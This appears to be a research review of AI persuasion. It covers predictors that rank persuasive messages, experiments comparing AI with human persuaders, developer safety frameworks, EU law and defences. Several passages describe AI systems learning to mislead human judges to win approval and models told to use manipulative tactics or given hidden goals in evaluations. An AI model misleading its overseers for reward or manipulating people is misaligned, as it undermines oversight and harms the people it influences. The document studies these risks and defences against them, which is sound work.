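Using a predictor to select a statement is not steering as long as the conclusion comes from the group's members. One test is to give the machine a group with the opposite opinions and see whether the statement changes to match. If a government allowed only drafts that favoured lower speed limits, the statement would fail that test. The predictor would then be finding the version of the government's conclusion that the group was most likely to accept. Members could not easily detect this, since they wouldn't see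 the excluded drafts.

The case is harder when nobody favours a particular policy but the machine's designers want agreement. Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximise group approval, but a statement that everyone wants safe roads would probably get high approval and settle nothing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by a critic, Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading of Habermas, deliberation need not aim at consensus. If the designers decide beforehand that a group should agree and choose statements for that purpose, they steer it towards agreement, though not towards any particular policy.

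The way the machine combines predicted ratings also affects which statement it chooses. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and another 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied members, so neither choice is neutral. In a representative UK sample, the views of separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. The groups may have found the same good reasons, or the drafts may have been slanted. People could have rated the statements highly in either case.

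Members of these groups can at least object to the statement. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that reading, writing and returning to a discussion still take people's time, and explores handing the deliberation to AI representatives. Using representatives would remove many of the human objections that could correct a bad forecast, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that many forecasts would need correcting.

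### Designs that reduce the incentive

The simplest precaution is for developers to choose the question, the background reading, the time allowed and the judges before the AI system acts, and to let the system supply only an answer. In the example above, this removes the 45 points that the wrong answer gained from its explanation. But this precaution works best when the judges can reach a sound verdict from the material they are given, and scalable oversight mostly concerns tasks where they can't.

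Hearing opposing arguments lets judges keep using the system's help. The evidence for this approach is strongest when the debaters can cite material that the judge can verify, the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and length limits stop either side from winning by saying more. An opponent can't correct a bias in the procedure itself, such as a badly framed question. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also miss the same errors.

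A third approach rewards the system based on the verdict of judges who never saw its explanation. A separate group reads the explanation and uses the answer, but their opinion doesn't affect the reward. Wen and colleagues ran something close to this as a check. For each passage, several people with no time limit had already worked out the right answer without seeing the model's argument. When the researchers rewarded the models for correctness instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

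That is encouraging, but the researchers already had the correct answers. On new questions, the independent judges might be wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate, so scoring against unaided judges could mean training on much less accurate verdicts. Giving those judges the full source material and more time would help, but they could then check fewer answers. Another option is to judge advice by its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) applies hindsight simulation to training on human feedback, although a simulated outcome is itself a forecast that a system might learn to exploit.

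Developers can also design the reward so that influencing judges doesn't increase it. Instead of *V*(*a*, *m*), the system receives *V*(*a*, *m*₀), the approval its answer would have had with the plain explanation. To estimate *V*(*a*, *m*₀), developers would have to show the plain version to a random sample of judges, much as a campaign can send some messages at random. The system could still influence judges by accident, because the objective doesn't penalise misleading explanations.

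This rule also gives no credit for a good explanation, such as a proof that shows people why a surprising answer is right. On questions with known answers, developers could instead reward explanations for widening the gap between approval of right and wrong answers. In the example, the gap is 30 points with plain explanations and −10 with persuasive ones, so the persuasive ones would earn less reward. The system might still learn to explain honestly only on the kinds of questions developers can check.

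## How much do people's views move outside experiments?

In the experiments with British adults, conversations with an AI moved people by roughly 6 to 12 points without a predictor, and using one to choose the AI's replies added 2 or 3 points at best. How far anyone could steer the public therefore depends mainly on how persuasive AI is without a predictor, how long its effects last and how many people it can reach.

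### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

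| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far they had moved each person and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which could be chance. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment, where it did slightly better than its overall average.)

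The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. These persuaders moved people as far as the coached debaters did, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

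Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this mainly to information. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment. But the published figures imply that the coached debaters matched the AI that made 12 claims while making only about five per conversation themselves, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also changed speed and length together, and long, instant replies may give people less chance to think of counterarguments.

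In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and they might do better face to face.

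### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is 0.6 points, and the top of the interval is about 3 points, well below the AI's 8-point lead over ordinary crowd workers.

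The review covers older technology. Its search ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several studies used GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single message instead of a conversation. The review's statistics are weak evidence about which of these differences matters. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages only in a statistical model that estimated five influences from 12 results. The same analysis estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

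The human competitors also differed. Nearly half of the review's participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared a chatbot with a video. A chatbot can be only as persuasive as a professionally made video and still be more persuasive than a person typing.

A similar experiment that three of the same researchers ran later is a better test of whether AI has improved. In the 2025 study, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer models on the same question. The models increased support by 20.3 points, while a campaign advertisement increased it by 13.5. These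 figures count people who support the policy, so they are not comparable with movement on a 0–100 scale. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, so the gain may come partly from length.

The 2026 comparison covered seven models and 19,145 participants, but its direct evidence that AI beats advertising comes from only four models and one issue. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers borrowed an estimate from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement against 13.6 for the models. A second experiment, with GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, had no advertisement.

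This study also gives some reason to doubt that facts are what persuade people, because telling models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

### Elections, and what remains months later

Views on policy questions like these may be easier to shift than support for a candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, typically for about six minutes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can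 influence voters* (2025) reports that similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points.

David Rand, one of the researchers, said that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote, though he cautioned that people may not vote as they intend. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Argyle says the chatbots in the United States changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they viewed their own candidate.

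About a third of the American effect remained after a month, a little over 1 point for the Trump supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

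A remaining effect of two points is still large for one 14-minute conversation. But if a campaign held such conversations in spring, little of their effect would remain in November unless it repeated them, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### The sceptical case

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that this will matter as much as some claim, because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He notes that conversations in the 42,000-person experiment were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. But a single message can reach people who would never start a conversation. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he adds that political messages compete for scarce attention and that people are sceptical of them.

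Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. His main evidence is the November 2026 US midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of that was for Republicans, who lost badly. He argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had changed minds, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

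The failure of AI-generated political advertisements to sway voters is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion the experiments measured, because the advertisements were mostly videos, not chatbots that answer a voter's objections. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that put Democratic politicians inside a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, suggests the advertisements failed partly because they were often absurd.

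The election result also has no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The last polls would already reflect any minds changed before they were taken. The presidential advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied moved survey respondents by 0.8 points immediately after viewing, an effect that a four-point polling error would easily hide. The midterms make a very large effect of AI advertising unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a small one.

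### Getting people to reply

The sceptics have a stronger case on attention. Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework splits persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to take part. To measure reception, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

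Campaigns in 2026 had similar results. CBS News describes one Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, whose team sent 23,000 texts from an AI agent and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. The average effect on everyone contacted is

share who converse × effect on those who do.

If the people who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average across all 23,000 would be about 0.2 points. If a predictor added 2 points to the effect of each conversation, that average would rise by only 0.03 points, while doubling the number of replies would add another 0.2. A campaign in this position has more to gain from predicting what makes people reply than from predicting which argument will persuade them.

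Some evidence suggests AI can help with that first step. Market Business News' *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* describes a trial with more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. The share who clicked was 9.4 percentage points higher for AI-generated videos personalised with purchase history than for personalised images, and 6.5 points higher than for a generic video. The trial varied several features at once, so personalisation may not explain the gain, and the results do not show that sales increased.

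Chatbots can be economical even if few people reply. Chen and colleagues estimated that they cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. However, this comparison depends on their assumptions about real-world effects. They assumed that 100% of a chatbot's effect in a survey would survive in real life, but only 1% of an advertisement's, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements. With the experts' median answer of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

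### Chatbots people already use

The companies behind popular chatbots don't have to win people's attention, since users come to them. Kalla's eight-week experiment with 3,160 participants is the best test of what such a company could do. Covert arguments, made only when the topic came up, moved people's views by about 1 percentage point, but one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a conversation like that.

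The covert effect may have been small because people resisted the arguments or because they rarely heard any. If the topic seldom arose, a chatbot that raised it more often could have more influence, though users would also be more likely to notice. If the effect is real, it could still matter at scale, since one percentage point of 10 million users is 100,000 people. But with about 1,000 people per group, an effect of this size would be hard to distinguish from zero without adjusting for participants' earlier views.

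### Opponents and hidden campaigns

Experiments usually give participants one persuader, whereas voters hear from several. Suppose equal numbers of Trump and Harris supporters had talked to the other side's chatbot in 2024. Trump supporters would have moved nearly 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump, for a net shift of about 0.8 points towards Harris across the two groups. Competition cancels much of the effect only if both sides can use similar systems and reach similar numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favour one side even then by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

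Covert campaigns are harder to assess. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In 2026, the network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

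These are only the operations that investigators caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might be discovered only much later. The Zurich accounts were active on ChangeMyView for about four months without the moderators' knowledge. But a covert campaign that changed the views of millions of people would be hard to hide, so the lack of known successes is reasonable evidence against very large effects. It is much weaker evidence against effects from private messages or from a campaign aimed at a few thousand voters.

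### Do campaigns and advertisers use predictors?

Campaigns already use AI to score voters, but the scores CBS News describes measure support for a candidate rather than persuasion. Convos.ai, which supplies texting agents, rates each person during the conversation from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again, but someone who scores 50 may be open to argument or simply uninterested.

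Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it has trained an agent in deep canvassing, a technique built on long, sympathetic listening. It reports sending more than 3 million texts and holding more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. It also says that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. These are the firm's own figures, and they measure engagement. To measure persuasion, it would have to text a random half of a voter list and later survey both halves, including people who never replied.

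There is even less evidence for simulated audiences of voters or customers. A firm selling one might show that its simulated voters' opinions match a poll, but Pew Research Center's digital twins missed real survey results by an average of 12 points. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the simulation can choose effective messages. To show that, the firm would need to test the simulation's top-ranked message on real people against one picked at random from messages good enough to send, since beating a deliberately weak message would prove little. Campaigns that already test advertisements on real respondents would also need evidence that the simulation predicts the measured effects well enough to replace some of those respondents.

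## What can limit the use of prediction for manipulation?

A developer can't tell from a predictor's output whether someone is using it for manipulation, because all users submit text and get back numbers. A health agency might use it to find which of five vaccination reminders will persuade the most readers. A moderation team that has time to check 100 of 10,000 false posts might use it to find the ones that would change the most minds, and a propagandist might use it to choose which of the same posts to spread.

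A request to write propaganda is easier to recognise than a request to rank drafts, because it usually includes the goal, and a chatbot can refuse it. But a rule that covers only writing would not prevent selection. A campaign could write its drafts by hand, or with an open model that doesn't refuse, and use a second system only to rank them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with British adults, a predictor built from GPT-4o chose among drafts from a small Llama model, so a ban on political writing by GPT-4o would not have stopped it. Selection also works on messages that no AI wrote, such as the ready-made advertisements that Tappin and colleagues matched to viewers.

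### How developers test for the risk

Developers mostly test how well a model writes or talks. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes a test that uses the forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum and had its models answer the same kind of post. Evaluators then read posts with a human or AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated that a random reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini beat a random human one roughly 80% to 90% of the time, which it treats as the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. OpenAI would have considered a result well above 95% a sign of superhuman persuasion.

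The evaluators, who had not written the posts, judged whether an argument was persuasive, but nobody measured whether it changed their own views. The test also covers only a single reply, while most of the large effects in later experiments came from conversations.

Noisy grades make the percentile hard to interpret too, because they pull the result towards 50%. Suppose the quality of human replies follows a normal distribution, and each grade contains a random error as large as the spread in quality. An AI that always wrote as well as the 99th-percentile human reply would then win this share of comparisons:

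Φ(2.33 / √3) = 0.91.

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value, 2.33 is the number of standard deviations from the average to the 99th percentile, and √3 combines the spread in human quality with the errors in the two grades. Such a model would miss the 95% mark even though it writes better than nearly everyone. Averaging several grades for each reply would reduce this problem.

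OpenAI ran three other persuasion tests, two of them on another AI. The figures for the two games come from o3-mini before OpenAI added its safety measures.

| Test | Who judges or responds | Result for o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short political posts | People pick the more persuasive of two | Less persuasive than GPT-4o |
| Con-artist game | GPT-4o, which has $100 to spend | Got a payment in 79% of games, but only 9% of the money |
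| Codeword game | GPT-4o, which must not be tricked into saying a word | Won 73% of games |

None of the four tests measured whether a model can predict which message would work, so a model could pass them all and still be useful for choosing effective messages.

Google DeepMind tests its models in conversations with people. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues there told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They counted the manipulative tactics it used and measured whether participants changed their beliefs and would commit money afterwards. The number of tactics did not consistently predict success. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that success in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health. A developer therefore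 can't assume that a result on one topic holds for others, or judge how effectively a model manipulates people by counting tactics in its transcripts.

These experiments are a better guide than a game between two chatbots, but they took more than 10,000 participants. They also have to keep the stakes low, since it would be unethical to talk people into decisions that hurt them. Google DeepMind has published its materials so that others can run the same studies.

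### Prediction as a cheap test of persuasion

Rescala and colleagues suggest using a model's ability to tell which arguments appeal to which people as a proxy for its ability to target political messages. Researchers can test how well any model recognises persuasive arguments with the same set of old debates with known votes, whereas they need a new experiment for every new model to measure how well it persuades.

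A model's skill at predicting which arguments persuade can be a very poor proxy for how persuasive its own messages are. In their tests, GPT-4 identified the more convincing side in 60.5% of debates, GPT-3.5 in 42.7%, and Llama 2 in 24.9%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-3.5's low score would have given false reassurance, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments it moved people by 8.4 points, almost as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved them by 8.6. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4, but that should have widened the gap.

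The proxy makes more sense as a test of how well a model selects messages, because a campaign would use the predictor to rank them. Even then, a model can predict votes by guessing people's politics, which doesn't help anyone choose a message. A low score is also weak evidence about what the model could do after training on outcomes.

Unpublished results from message experiments would allow a closer test. The model would rank the messages in each set, and the developer would compare the measured effect of its first choice with the set's average. By repeating this over many sets, the developer could estimate the gain from selection without recruiting new participants. Developers could run this test on every model and save the expensive conversations for models that do well or have changed a lot.

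### What the companies have committed to

The largest developers publish frameworks that list which abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. That harm must be severe, impossible for people to have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

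OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and work towards labelling AI-made content.

The evidence gives this decision some support. Most of the effect of a conversation fades within months, and few people answer a campaign's chatbot at all. Effects this limited are far from causing thousands of deaths. But the definition covers only physical and economic harm. A campaign that swung a close election with better-chosen messages might cause neither directly, and the result would be hard to reverse.

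The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a "research category", an ability it studies because it might become dangerous later. The objection seems fair, since the category exists for risks that do not yet meet the criteria. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

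Fortune also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models with extra training for a particular purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor was a fine-tuned model. Under the 2025 text, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its danger thresholds, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless the company has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. So even if OpenAI restored persuasion to its list, a specialised predictor might go untested.

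In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the level for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material without generative AI did. The model was not significantly better at this than earlier models, and it stayed below the "alert threshold", which the company sets slightly below the level for harmful manipulation.

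Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the capability level for manipulation and raised the recommended security for models that reach it, to guard against theft by insiders and non-government groups. It still calls the level exploratory, and argues against even stricter security on the grounds that manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself.

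However, the level covers only beliefs that change "over the course of interactions with the model". This leaves out a model that ranks a campaign's leaflets, because it never interacts with the people who read them. Google DeepMind could close this gap by including belief changes caused by messages that a model selects.

### Would European law catch a system that only ranks?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. To be banned, a system must materially distort people's behaviour and, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, it must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban covers effects as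 well as aims, so it can apply even if the company didn't intend any of this.

The Act's ban can apply to a system that ranks arguments without writing them, if its other conditions are met. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce predictions or recommendations, and the ban covers using a system as well as selling one. If a lender uses a predictor to find the pitch most likely to get each indebted pensioner to accept a ruinous loan, the ban probably applies, whoever wrote the pitches, because the lender is exploiting a vulnerability and the financial harm is easy to show.

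A campaign for lower speed limits that sends each voter whichever accurate statistic is predicted to persuade them most probably doesn't violate the Act. Its messages are true, and it would be hard to show that shifting someone's support by two or three points did them significant harm. Yet the campaign is steering its readers, and by Klenk's definition it is manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one, and the Act also counts harm to groups. A regulator could make that argument, but would need to show what effect choosing each voter's statistic had.

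The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Signatories with the most powerful models commit to assessing and reducing large-scale risks, of which the code lists four: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company follows the code and a similar Californian law, therefore covers harmful manipulation, which the company had dropped from its own framework.

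The commitment is weak because OpenAI's document sets out levels of danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation. Its definition of manipulation includes the use of a model for influence operations or election interference, which is broad enough to include ranking. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs a network of fake accounts, but it is less likely to catch one who asks which of 12 paragraphs is the most convincing, and it doesn't cover an open model running on somebody's own computer. The code also doesn't cover small, specialised predictors such as the random forest that Hoang and colleagues trained on forum replies, which isn't a general-purpose model.

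### Restricting access

Even if the law and the frameworks mostly don't cover selection, the people who build predictors could limit who uses them. The scarcest thing needed to build one is data on what persuaded people. A group without Hackenburg and colleagues' training conversations would have to pay thousands of participants to produce its own, so withholding such data could slow imitators. Restricting the ChangeMyView discussions would achieve little, because copies have been public for about a decade.

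When researchers keep their data secret, others can't check the results, as the Zurich experiment showed. Rescala and colleagues released their data and code so that people could keep testing new models.

As a compromise, developers can keep the predictor on their own servers and limit how many messages each user can score. Choosing among 20 drafts for each of seven replies takes 140 scores per conversation, or 140 million for a million conversations. Research usually needs far fewer. Chen and colleagues' test of whether models change their minds like people used 6,032 replies. An allowance of 10,000 scores would cover that test, but only about 70 conversations in which every reply is chosen from 20 drafts.

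The limit would mainly prevent a campaign from selecting messages for each person or each reply. A campaign could still score 12 advertisements and show the best one to everybody. Larger studies would need an exemption, so someone would have to judge applications, and researchers who aren't backed by a well-known university may find it harder to get an exemption.

### Disclosure and consent

Labels that identify AI-made content, which OpenAI supports, have the same weakness as rules about writing. A leaflet written by a person would carry no label even if the sender had used a predictor to pick it from a thousand drafts. A more useful disclosure would state that the sender used a predictor, what it was meant to increase, and what information about the reader it used. The sender could also keep the rejected drafts and their scores for a regulator or auditor. Those records would show whether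 the campaign rejected accurate messages in favor of false ones, and would help an outsider apply either El-Sayed and colleagues' account of manipulation or Klenk's.

Telling readers may not protect them much, because the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example knows the prosecutor wants a conviction and still often convicts. The records would probably help more.

If participants in an experiment are told in advance that a message was picked to persuade them, they may respond differently. Researchers can instead get consent in general terms and explain the rest afterwards, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Akbulut and colleagues ended their studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. Explaining afterwards works when researchers recruit the participants, but on a public forum they may be unable to reach everyone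 who read a message.

Rules for forum research should therefore distinguish between studying what people posted and intervening in what they read. Requiring researchers to get consent from the moderators and the affected users before posting AI-written replies would have stopped the Zurich experiment. It would also make studies less realistic, because users who volunteer may be more open to persuasion, or more suspicious, than those who don't. Even so, a less realistic study seems better than profiling and deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

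Requiring every past poster's consent before analysing public discussions would be much more damaging. Tan and colleagues' main collection contains about 1.1 million posts and replies, and many of their writers would be impossible to find. A platform could write permission into its terms of service and still build predictors from its users' posts, while outside researchers could no longer study what such predictors do. Removing usernames and honouring deletion requests would protect posters with less harm to research, though distinctive posts can still identify people.

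### Flagging manipulative messages

Defenders could also use AI to warn readers or moderators about manipulation, but a filter that flagged every persuasive technique would flag nearly everything. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations in which people asked five language models for information or advice. Although the models had no instructions to persuade anyone, an automated labeller found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 messages, most often an appeal to logic.

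A filter restricted to the nastier techniques, such as appeals to fear and threats, would flag people more often than chatbots, including people describing something frightening that really happened to them. Of 372 Reddit comments on the same topics, 63% contained at least one technique, a far smaller share than of the AI messages. But the human comments appealed to negative emotions more often, by about 10 percentage points, and only they contained threats. The flagged messages also may not be the ones that change minds, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict success.

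A predictor is more useful for deciding what people should check first. Moderators could rank posts by

priority = chance the claim is false × predicted effect on a reader × number of readers.

A gripping true story would rank low for review because it is probably true, and a dull falsehood would rank low because it would persuade few people. If the predictor is wrong, the moderators waste some time, but nobody loses a post automatically. The method needs a separate check on whether posts are accurate, since a persuasion score is a poor measure of truth. It also needs access to a predictor, and strict limits on access would take this tool away from small forums and independent fact-checkers sooner than from a well-funded campaign, which can build its own.

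Propagandists can also use a public detector. Suppose it flags half of a campaign's 12 drafts, regardless of how persuasive they are. The campaign can discard those and send the most persuasive of the other six. By the selection formula, it keeps about 78% of the gain from choosing among all 12. Readers still benefit if the flagged drafts were the deceptive ones. Keeping the detector private would make it harder to evade this way, but outside researchers could no longer check whether it flags some groups' ordinary speech more often than others'.
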